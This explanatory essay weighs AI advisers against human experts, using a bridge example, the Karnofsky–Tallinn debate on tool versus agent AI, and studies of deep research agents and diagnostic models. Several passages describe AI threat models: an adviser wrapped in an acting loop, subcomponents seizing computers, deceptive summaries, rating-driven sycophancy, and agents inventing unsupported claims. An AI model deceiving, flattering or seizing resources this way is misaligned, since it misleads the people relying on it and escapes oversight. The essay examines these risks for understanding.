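# Whether to trust an AI adviser's analysis over a human expert's

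## What is an advisory AI system, and why set its word against an expert's?

An advisory AI system answers questions and recommends actions, but leaves it to a person to act. A patient who types symptoms into ChatGPT is using one, and so is a civil servant who asks a ministry's own system what the law allows. A few years ago, they would have asked a doctor or a lawyer, or gone without advice. Now they can ask the expert, the system or both, and when the answers differ, someone has to choose which to believe.

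Most advisory systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers on an enormous quantity of writing. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right one more likely. Further training, on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, makes the model respond to questions. What the model learns about steel or kidneys is stored in the same numbers as its grammar, not in a table of checked facts. This is part of why it can explain a subject well and then get a detail wrong without any change in tone.

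A deep research agent is an advisory AI system that searches many sources and writes a long report with citations. It runs a language model in a loop. The model splits the question into parts, sends queries to a search engine, processes the results, searches again for whatever is still missing, and then writes the report. The agent draws a conclusion, which a search engine leaves to the reader, and supports it with reasons and references. A consultant does much the same, so it is natural to compare the agent's report with an expert's.

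Many people already ask AI systems for advice. In the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, the form in which most people encounter these systems. The figure was 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. One in five adults said they use chatbots for medical advice. Practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts in September 2026, more than any other topic, according to OpenAI's own count as reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). That category includes tutoring as well as how-to advice, so it is only a rough guide to how often people want a recommendation.

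Governments also consult AI systems. In May 2026 Japan's Digital Agency extended a trial of its in-house system, Gennai, across the ministries, and the trial covers about 180,000 government employees, according to The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants* (2026). The number who use the system may be much smaller. On 30 October the agency began testing an application that searches past answers and drafts replies to questions from parliament, as News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* reported. Departments had been spending an average of seven hours and 16 minutes drafting such answers.

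### Two opinions about a bridge

In an invented example, an official must decide whether to close an old road bridge. The engineer who inspected it says it has 12 safe years left. An advisory AI system, using the inspection records and what it could find about bridges of the same type, estimates 6. If the engineer is right, there is time to plan a replacement while traffic keeps crossing, but there may not be if the system is right. The official is not an engineer and cannot redo either calculation.

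A driver who follows a bad route from a navigation app finds out within the hour, but the official will have to wait years to learn who was right. If the official closes the bridge, they may never find out, because nobody will see how long it would have lasted under traffic.

### An adviser that only reports

A powerful AI that only answers questions was already called an oracle AI when Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued about the idea in 2011. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, supported the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Their exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), began with a phone call on 10 May and continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky doubted that the institute's research would matter, partly because he expected a very capable AI to work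 like Google Maps, which displays a route to the driver's destination but does not steer the car. A driver who dislikes one of the roads can rule it out and ask for another route.

On 18 May he wrote the idea out in a few lines of pseudocode, a program sketched partly in ordinary language. The program turns the user's request into a rule that scores any outcome by how well it meets the request. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed store of data, and scores that outcome. Finally, it displays the highest-scoring action, broken into its parts, along with its predictions for different times and under different assumptions. In symbols, if D is the data, f(a, D) is the predicted outcome of action a, and U is the scoring rule, the program finds and displays the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is largest.

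In the bridge example, the loop's possible actions might be to close the bridge now, ban lorries, strengthen it or leave it alone. U represents how much the official values safety against money and long detours, and f is the forecast of how the steel and concrete will behave. The engineer and the system disagree about f. Neither has special authority on U, and an official who forgets this may mistake a recommendation to close the bridge for a finding about metal fatigue.

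Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, later recast the scheme as a contrast between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score highest, but a tool summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. A familiar product can combine the two functions. A reader asked Steve, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, about an assistant like Siri that could report the weather and also phone a hospital on request. He answered that this would definitely be an agent. A deep research agent, despite its name, is mostly a tool. It takes actions such as sending queries and opening pages, but Karnofsky allowed a tool a short list of safe actions, fixed in advance, for collecting data.

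Tallinn thought little separated an AI that advises from one that acts, because anyone could write a short "master" program that asks the adviser for the best action, executes it, and asks again. For example, the program could keep asking which data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, though he was less sure how much it could achieve by sending data alone. He mainly doubted that people would add it. He wrote that hooking a car up to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting, and that people connect software to the controls only once they are very confident it is safe. Tallinn replied that teams with competing systems would want to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human.

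2026 looks more like Tallinn's picture, at least in what people do with an adviser once they have one. On 26 October, Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform* reported that Gennai could now prepare the minutes of a meeting, summarise them and share them within a department, all from a single instruction. Previously, an official had to enter a separate prompt for each task. Circulating minutes is far less dangerous than removing the oxygen, and the agency may have had every reason to think it safe, which is the condition Karnofsky set. Still, the agency removed the person between steps without the pressure of an arms race, seemingly just to save staff some typing.

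Tallinn, too, worried about the prediction step. Karnofsky had asked which part of the pseudocode was supposed to be dangerous, since only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and machines, and Tallinn answered that it was that function. He argued that a program that forecasts well in every field has to be a general intelligence, so the line that says "predict" was "a rug" with all the problems underneath it. If someone asked the program a very hard question, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, it would contain powerful parts working towards an answer. Its designers would have to explain what stops those parts from doing damage in the process, for instance by taking over more computers.

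Karnofsky answered that predicting is different from doing. People work out the likely results of an action without performing it, and a formula that turns data into a forecast need not act on anything outside the machine. This seems right, and it shows how a forecaster could be harmless. But it doesn't show whether the forecast is any good, which is most of what the bridge official needs to know.

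Tallinn also listed manipulative answers among the side effects that Karnofsky would have to rule out. In his fullest reply, in 2012, Karnofsky argued that a tool has no goal of its own that deception could serve, so it may misread a question but there is no reason to expect it to deceive. Stuart Armstrong objected in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that people see only a summary of the plan, so whether they are misled depends on what the program treats as a good summary.

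Karnofsky's scenario required that the first AI to outdo people across the board be an adviser of this kind, that it have no side effects, and that nobody use it to build another kind. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance because of "too many ANDs" alone, and probably under 1% once he weighed the other evidence. Karnofsky replied that any prediction can be made to look like a long string of conditions, including the prediction that the institute's work would prove useful. They did not resolve this disagreement, but they agreed that the adviser would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

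Current advisory systems fit the pseudocode rather badly, and this weakens Karnofsky's assurance more than anything Tallinn wrote. The assurance covered programs that calculate and report in separate steps. A large language model produces both the figure of 6 years and the paragraph justifying it through the same piece-by-piece process. Many systems now write out some working before they answer, which restores part of the separation, but the working is also generated text and may not accurately record how the system reached the figure. Developers have also trained these models partly on people's ratings. The answer that pleases raters is often the true one, but where the two differ, training can favour the pleasing answer without anyone intending it.

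### Competence, honesty and who answers for it

"Can the system be trusted?" runs together three questions that can have different answers, and each of them applies to the engineer too.

An adviser's competence depends on how often its answers to this kind of question turn out to be right, and how much of the relevant information it takes into account. The engineer may have inspected hundreds of bridges but few of this design. The system may have drawn on far more literature about the design than any engineer could read, but have no information about a crack that the last inspection report left out.

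Judging a person's honesty means considering their candour and interests. An engineer has a motive to shade the figure if their firm would win the repair contract, or if they signed off the bridge as sound five years ago. For a machine, we can check whether its report matches the evidence and calculation behind it, without settling whether it has motives. A system that cites an inspection record for a measurement the record doesn't contain has failed on honesty in this sense, even if 6 years happens to be correct.

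An engineer who signs an assessment can be called to explain it, and may lose a licence or a lawsuit if the work was careless. An AI system has no licence to lose. Some liability for its advice might fall on its developer, the department that bought it, or the official who relied on it. Unless someone has settled this beforehand, the official will probably find out who is liable only after something goes wrong. Japan's Digital Agency has settled it in advance for its Gennai system, and News On Japan reported that officials remain responsible for final answers and policy decisions. This arrangement makes a draft more likely to be accurate only in so far as officials check it harder because they know they will take the blame.

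Karnofsky and Tallinn focused almost entirely on something close to the honesty question and on the physical side effects. They assumed competence because they were imagining a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task, and they said little about who would answer for its advice. An official in 2026 cannot assume competence, and it may be the hardest of the three to judge from outside.

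Credibility is how much belief an adviser's statement deserves, and persuasiveness is how much it gets. Human and AI advisers can both exploit the difference without meaning to. Suppose the official at first accepts the engineer's 12 years, then reads the system's report and decides that 8 is about right. The report was persuasive, but whether it deserved to be depends on things the official may never have checked, such as how the system's earlier estimates compared with what happened to the bridges. Length, fluency, a confident tone and a long list of references all persuade readers, and a language model can produce them easily whatever the quality of its analysis. An engineer's title and thirty years in the job also persuade readers, though these at least took some effort to acquire.

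Surveys of trust measure how much people believe an adviser, not whether they are right to. Among the half of US adults who never use chatbots, 76% gave distrust of their accuracy as a reason, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026). Those people may be too suspicious, or the one in five adults who take medical questions to a chatbot may be too trusting, or both groups may be right about the particular questions they have in mind. Similarly, knowing that someone deferred, meaning that they adopted an adviser's answer in place of their own judgement, doesn't show whether they were right to. An official who defers to the better adviser has done well even without following the reasoning, but if the official simply picks the more impressive report, it is only luck if the advice turns out to be good.

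## What makes an analysis thorough, and how can that be measured?

An official who wants to know which adviser looked harder at the bridge needs more to go on than an impression of the two reports. Coverage is the share of the relevant considerations that an analysis includes, and precision is the share of its points that are relevant. Depth of examination is how far the analysis takes each point, and validity is whether what it says is true and its conclusions follow. As formulas:

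- coverage = relevant points in the report ÷ all relevant points
- precision = relevant points in the report ÷ all points in the report
- depth = steps carried out ÷ steps needed, averaged over the relevant points in the report
- validity = true claims and sound inferences ÷ all claims and inferences in the report

Suppose 60 considerations bear on how long the bridge will last, such as road salt and the state of the bearings. The AI system's report lists 50 points, of which 30 are relevant. Its coverage is 30/60, or 50%, and its precision is 30/50, or 60%. If the system adds another 20 points and 5 of them are relevant, coverage rises to 58% but precision falls to 50%. The official has to read 15 irrelevant points to get 5 relevant ones, which may still be worthwhile if one of the five reveals a crack.

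These counts give a crack in a main girder the same weight as a loose handrail. To fix this, a grader can assign each consideration its own weight and divide the weight of what the report found by the total weight. If the crack has a weight of 20 and the other 59 considerations each have a weight of 1, a report that finds everything except the crack has 98% plain coverage and 75% weighted coverage. Someone has to choose the weights, and the engineer and the system might choose different ones.

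Depth can be measured by how many steps of the analysis a report completes. A full treatment of the salt, for example, might have four steps: mention it, give the measured salt content of the deck, work out how fast the steel is corroding, and calculate how much strength the bridge will lose. A report that only mentions the salt gets a quarter of the marks for that point. Validity is the hardest of these measures to express as an average, because a report could be right about 29 points out of 30, and the one mistake could be a corrosion rate that changes an estimate from 12 years to 6.

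With enough expertise and time, a reader can judge precision, depth and validity from the report and its sources. The reader can't judge coverage this way, because coverage is the share of all relevant considerations that the report includes, and nobody has a full list of them. An adviser who had that list would include everything on it in the report.

### Estimating the length of an unknown list

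Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for estimating how many considerations are relevant to a question.

Suppose two people search separately for things that bear on the bridge. The first finds 40 relevant items and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. So the first searcher found 20 of the second's 30 items, or two-thirds. If those 30 are a fair sample of everything relevant, then the first searcher found about two-thirds of everything, and the total is 40 ÷ 2/3 = 60. In general, if the searchers find n₁ and n₂ items with m in common, the estimated total is

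N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different items, so about 10 are still missing, though the estimate doesn't show which ones.

The method assumes that one searcher is no more likely to find an item because the other found it. This fails if they use the same sources. Suppose there are 60 items, but both searchers start from the same inspection report and design manual, so they have 25 items in common rather than 20. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. The first searcher appears to have covered 83% of the list but has actually covered 67%. Together they have found 45 items, so the estimate implies that only 3 are missing, when the true number is 15. The estimate will also be too low without any shared document if some items are obvious and others obscure, because both searchers will find the obvious ones.

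This matters when checking one AI system with another. Two language models that learned from much of the same text and use similar search engines will tend to find the same things, and the large overlap will look like evidence that little is missing. Running the same system twice is worse. The engineer and the system make a better pair, but both worked from the inspection records, so if the last inspector left out a crack, neither is likely to list it. The official should therefore treat an estimate of 60 as a minimum, unless the searchers deliberately divided up the work, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

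### Grading against a rubric

The official could also borrow a list from experts who have written about similar cases. Evaluators turn such a list into a rubric, a set of requirements that a grader marks one by one as met or unmet. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. It used language models to sort the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and to pick out the questions that recurred within each type. This produced 921 questions, and the median question was supported by 14 reports.

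One of these questions is which capabilities give an oil and gas producer an advantage over comparable firms, and whether the advantage can last. A report must deliver certain results to answer it, including a comparison with other firms. Each result has yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether the report names the other firms and gives comparable figures for them. A report that compares the producer with an industry average instead of other firms gets zero for that result, no matter how many of its checkpoints the report passes. There are 8,160 checkpoints in all. Questions that most expert reports address count half as much as the rarer, more searching ones.

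A single expert's report was a poor list of the questions an analysis should cover. In the median type, a report covered 54% of the type's questions on average. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. When Wang and colleagues graded AI reports only on the questions in the expert report that each task came from, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points, so using one expert's work as the answer key will probably overstate how complete an AI's analysis is. Pooling reports gives a fuller list, but a score of 100% only means that an analysis covered every question the pooled analysts raised repeatedly, and the rubric will still omit anything the whole profession overlooks.

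Ten AI models, working as deep research agents, then wrote reports on 99 tasks, and two other AI set-ups graded them. One of these judges ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also among the ten models under test, and the other ran on GPT-6-luna. They agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints, but some of this would have happened by chance. One judge said yes 56% of the time and the other 48%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes 27% of the time and no 23% of the time, and so agreed on about half the checkpoints. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

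kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.854 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.71.

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree, so 0.71 is fairly good.

The checkpoints establish only whether an analysis is present, not whether it is right. To assess validity, the same judges looked for ten kinds of flaw in the evidence and reasoning, and the median kappa was 0.16. The highest was 0.29, for calculation errors. On the rule about source qualifications, one judge flagged 341 of 9,196 questions and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common. They still agreed on 96% of the questions, because both nearly always found nothing wrong, but kappa was just 0.04. Reporting only the percentage of agreement between AI judges can therefore be very misleading when the flaw is rare.

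Wang and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap, though they didn't test them separately. A checkpoint defines what counts as a pass, whereas under a rule against "overstated" claims each judge has to decide where overstatement begins. The flaws were also rarer than the checkpoints, and the judges ran with different settings. Whatever the reason, the official could place some trust in an AI judge's confirmation that a report compares the bridge with others of its type, but two AI judges might easily disagree about whether the comparison supports a figure of 6 years.

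Two AI judges can also agree and both be wrong. The first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' answers. Agreement with the two judges, measured by kappa, was 0.49 for one and 0.43 for the other. The sample overrepresented disputed checkpoints, so some drop in agreement was likely, but no independent expert repeated the exercise.

### What an agent retrieves and then leaves out

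Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took their list for *DRBench Pro* from Wikipedia. They chose two topics in each of 24 subject areas and followed links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, selected which links to keep. From each resulting tree they took three smaller trees with ten main branches each. The model then wrote a research question for each smaller tree and a rubric item for each link in it. This produced 144 questions and 44,102 rubric items, or about 306 items per question. The agents saw only the questions.

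Because each item has a place in a tree, Huang and colleagues could score breadth and depth separately. Breadth (B) is how well a report covers the ten branches, which count equally. Depth (D) is how far it follows a chain of related facts along a branch. A distant fact earns less credit if the report skips the link that leads to it. The overall score for a question is the geometric mean, √(B × D), which is low if either part is low. On a question about the British film and television mogul Lew Grade, Perplexity's deep research agent scored 27 for breadth and 55 for depth, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 and 30. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 39 and 40, although the first report was much deeper and the second much broader.

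The tree-based scoring seems worth the added complexity. When three experts rated 72 of the reports, their rankings of overall quality had an average correlation of 0.83 with the tree-based scores, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of the items covered.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, at 57% overall. Since another Claude model had built the test, Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten of the cases with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its score dropped from 57% to 40%. A coverage score depends on who makes the list of points to cover, and a different list-maker can change it by 17 points.

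A report can miss something because the agent never found it or because the agent found it and left it out. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues ran seven language models on 24 of the questions, with a fixed copy of Wikipedia as their only source, and graded both the material each agent retrieved and the report it wrote. The reports failed to fully cover 47% of the rubric items that the retrieved material had fully covered. The best model fully covered 66% of such items in its reports, and the worst fully covered 36%.

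Not all of these omissions are failures. A report has to be selective, and many of the missing items are details that a good editor might cut. For example, one item for a history of roguelikes, video games in which a character's death is usually permanent, was that tabletop games use permanent death too. All seven models also kept far more of the facts one link from the main topic than of those three links away, as an editor probably would. The best of them, Qwen3.8 Max, kept 88% of the nearest facts and 46% of the most distant. But distance in links is a poor guide to importance. The official would want to know that a blocked drain on the bridge can let salt water reach the bearings, and that a seized bearing can then crack the girder, even though the cracked girder is several links from "bridge".

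A deep research agent may have retrieved a page about the bearings even if its report doesn't mention them, so a follow-up question is worthwhile. The official can ask what the agent found on the subject and left out, or look through its list of opened pages if the product shows one. Neither will help if the search never found such a page.

### Why long reports look thorough

An official who can't count what an analysis leaves out will tend to judge its thoroughness by its length, fluency and number of references. In a human expert's report, these were at least evidence of weeks of work, but an AI system can produce them in minutes.

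Length somewhat affects coverage, because facts take up space. When Huang and colleagues asked for reports of about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its score fell from 49% to 43%. But length predicts scores poorly across different agents. Perplexity's deep research agent averaged nearly 9,000 words and scored 46%, while Grok 4.5 averaged about 1,700 and scored 51%.

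To measure how an explanation's length affects readers, an experimenter has to vary the length while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answers were correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and the wording expressed high, medium or low confidence. The long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34.

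People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in the same answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but users don't normally see those.

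The models in this experiment are old, and few of the participants knew the subjects, though the official doesn't either. Newer models may write explanations that are more useful to a reader. But a 9,000-word report is far longer than 115 words, so its length may influence a reader more.

Later findings on the length of answers are less clear. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers by GPT-5. Seven of the answers contained planted errors. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. This might mean that a short answer gives people too little to check and a long one tires them. But different problems had answers of different lengths, so perhaps the errors in the medium ones were easier to spot. With only 24 participants, the margins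 of error also overlap. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warm and personalised chatbots, the length of the answers didn't predict how much users' confidence changed. Length varied along with personalisation, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length, but it does count against the idea that longer answers are always more convincing.

The presence of an explanation may matter more than its exact length. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants trusted the objectively worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Participants in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also rated answers that took 9 to 20 seconds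 to appear as more thoughtful than answers that took 2 seconds.

Graders with a rubric seem less swayed by length. Wang and colleagues made 30 reports 40% longer by adding either irrelevant material or repeated paragraphs, and found no detectable rise in the scores. Their test could only rule out gains above about 3 points, and they didn't try the more natural kind of padding, which stays on topic but adds nothing.

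### Citations, and whether they support the claims

Citations should be a better sign of thoroughness than length, because readers can follow them, but few readers do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and randomly assigned them to see answers with no citations, one or five (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some participants saw search results that matched the answer, while others saw irrelevant citations taken from earlier participants' questions. The software added both kinds after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they couldn't have made it more accurate.

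Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and even hovering over a citation number to see a web address counted as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

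Five citations earned no more trust than one in this experiment. But in *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12,000 votes from people who had compared two anonymous answers to a question they had asked, and found that answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer answers. This is only a correlation, and the answers with more citations may have won because they contained more information. However, when the researchers used a language model to sort the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). The two figures would probably be further apart if users had been reading the cited pages.

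Invented citations have reached clients and courts, but it is harder to notice when a real source doesn't contain the claim it is cited for. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 runs of each of two deep research systems for claims in the final report that the retrieved evidence didn't support. Such claims appeared in 25 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 80 runs of Step Deep Research, which used a smaller model, Step-3.5-Flash. Step Deep Research tended to make up material when a report's structure called for something the search hadn't found. It also ignored conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one of them in 23 runs, compared with 10 for Open Deep Research.

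These figures count reports with any unsupported claims, so a report with one counts the same as a report full of them. The judge was GPT-5, the same model that wrote the better system's reports, so it may have graded them leniently. Yu and colleagues also compared claims with everything the agent had retrieved rather than with the page it cited, which is an easier test to pass. Still, the gap between 25 and 80 is large enough to suggest that the official should find out how the particular system performs before relying on a figure for deep research agents in general.

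The official can also open some of the cited pages and see whether they contain what the report attributes to them, which takes no engineering knowledge. Three checks are too few, because if a quarter of the citations were bad, three chosen at random would all be fine 42% of the time (0.75³), but ten would all be fine only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). It makes sense to check every citation behind the 6-year estimate as well, since a random sample could easily miss the one that matters.

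## Do AI systems now give more thorough analysis than human experts?

AI systems do on some tasks, if someone has already written down the facts. A language model from 2024 correctly diagnosed emergency patients from their records more often than two doctors who read the same records. But agents that search for literature still find fewer than half of the papers that specialists cite. And when agents spent six days on open-ended research projects, they did the technical work competently but drew conclusions that specialists rejected.

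All of these results depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. The experts may have lacked things they normally rely on, such as a patient to examine. The model is often more than a year old by the time the results appear. The judges are usually experts, and sometimes they are judging an answer that competes with their own.

### Diagnosis from the same record

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared second opinions from doctors and from OpenAI's o1 on 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and *Science* published the results in April 2026. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in more detail.

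The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period, including only those the hospital later admitted. They divided each patient's record into three stages. The first, triage, included a nurse's notes, the main complaint and vital signs such as blood pressure. The second added the emergency doctor's history and examination, scan reports and blood tests. The third added the notes made on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1 and two internal medicine attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) received the same text and listed possible diagnoses. The preprint's description of this experiment doesn't include how long the physicians spent.

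Two other attending physicians, both co-authors, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had put the lists into a common format and cut them to five entries, and when the graders tried to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, they nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. This is how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

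| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it led the first physician by only two patients but still led the second by nine. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. My best guess is that a model can quickly list many illnesses that match a few symptoms, which helps less once a scan or blood test has pointed everyone to the answer.

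The task was narrower than an emergency doctor's job, which is often to decide who needs treatment at once and who can go home. Neither physician met the patients. From the second stage on, the record also included the treating doctors' own reasoning, so o1 and the two physicians were partly judging other people's conclusions.

The team's other experiments used o1-preview, a slightly earlier model, and two of them bear more directly on thoroughness. In one, graders scored how well written answers to 20 teaching cases documented their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and attending physicians on 28 of 80. The model did not have a clear lead, however, in listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage. These are the ones a doctor must not overlook, so they resemble the heavily weighted crack in the bridge example. The model's lists included a median of 92% of them, which was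 not significantly higher than the score for attending physicians or doctors in training. Only 18 cases were suitable for this comparison, so it could have missed a real difference.

o1-preview scored a median of 89% of the available points on five cases about what to do next for a patient. Doctors using their usual reference sources had scored 34% in an earlier study. The doctors' low score may partly reflect a rubric that rewards spelling out steps a doctor would take for granted.

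The preprint claimed "superhuman" performance in its title and in every experiment. The *Science* version dropped the word and acknowledges that o1-preview did not clearly improve on older models in some areas, including cannot-miss diagnoses.

### When the expert can examine the patient

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), doctors worked more as they normally do. Between April and November 2025, patients with an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic first typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ninety-eight patients completed the conversation and saw a doctor or nurse practitioner up to five days later.

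AMIE had only what the patient typed. The clinicians could examine the patient and look up the medical history. They also received AMIE's transcript and summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read them. The study therefore compared AMIE with clinicians who often had AMIE's help.

Three internists judged each case without knowing which answers came from AMIE and which from the clinicians. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the treatment plans were appropriate and safe. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. A sample of 98 can't establish that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good at diagnosis, but AMIE did well for a system that couldn't examine patients or open their files.

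AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one, or one very close to it, for 90% of patients. It was in the first three for 75% and at the top for 56%. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but a list of seven with one right answer also includes six wrong ones that a doctor might test for needlessly. Peter Brodeur, the first author of both studies, raised a similar worry about o1 in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, saying that a model can name the right illness and still recommend unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

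To hide which list was whose, the researchers cut the longer list to the length of the shorter before the judges saw them. The longer list was usually AMIE's, so this removed some of its extra coverage and some of its clutter, and the finding of similar quality applies only to the top of the list. The 90% figure partly measures agreement with a clinician's judgement, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, where a test had confirmed the diagnosis. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

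Neither study measured whether patients got better. A randomised trial could, but there have been few. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 of them used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials. Researchers can test newer models faster with simulated patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other systems with eight physicians on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Such tests give more current results, but they can't show how the systems or the physicians would cope with a real patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

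### Finding the papers that specialists cite

A literature search ought to suit an AI agent, which can open hundreds of pages without getting tired. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this against 72 survey articles about large language models, in which specialists review a field and sort its important papers into categories. They gave seven deep research agents the topic of each survey and counted how many of the papers the specialists had selected the agents found. The surveys covered 3,815 papers, an average of 53 per survey.

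The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that experts cited in their survey articles. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok found 12.8%, and the other four agents each found less than 7%. Three current agents took a later version of the test, and the best of them found only 25.1%. They found more mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. In 119 of the 504 original runs, the agent retrieved the survey article itself, which would have led it to the papers the experts cited.

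These scores are very low, but one expert's list may be an incomplete standard here, as it was for the financial reports. An agent could score poorly because it missed essential work or because it found different papers that were just as good.

Capture–recapture gives a rough way to tell these apart. If the expert and the agent each chose at random from N equally relevant papers, the agent's precision should be about 53/N. For o3 it was 29%:

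N ≈ 53 / 0.29 ≈ 180.

A topic in such a busy field could well have 180 relevant papers, so o3's score is compatible with a competent search. The weakest agent, Doubao, had a precision of 3.8%. For the same explanation to hold, each topic would need about 1,400 equally relevant papers, so it is much more likely that Doubao searched badly. The explanation is generous even to o3, because it treats experts' choices as random when they include the papers that everyone in the field knows, which a good agent should find.

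Scoring a second team of specialists on the same lists would help settle this. o3's 21% would be respectable if the specialists found 30% of the papers, but poor if they found 80%. *TaxoBench* has a human baseline only for the next step, in which people and models sorted papers they were given. On ten surveys, two people came much closer than the models to the experts' hierarchy of topics and subtopics, with an average similarity of 54% against 28%. Part of that gap arose because the models built shallower hierarchies, but the people still led on all ten surveys after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for depth.

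A different measure is based only on which papers are grouped together, with zero meaning agreement no better than chance. By this measure, the models' agreement with the experts was 36%, while the two people's agreement with each other was 23%. If informed people differ this much about how to group the same papers, they would probably also differ about which papers to include.

### Research with no answer key

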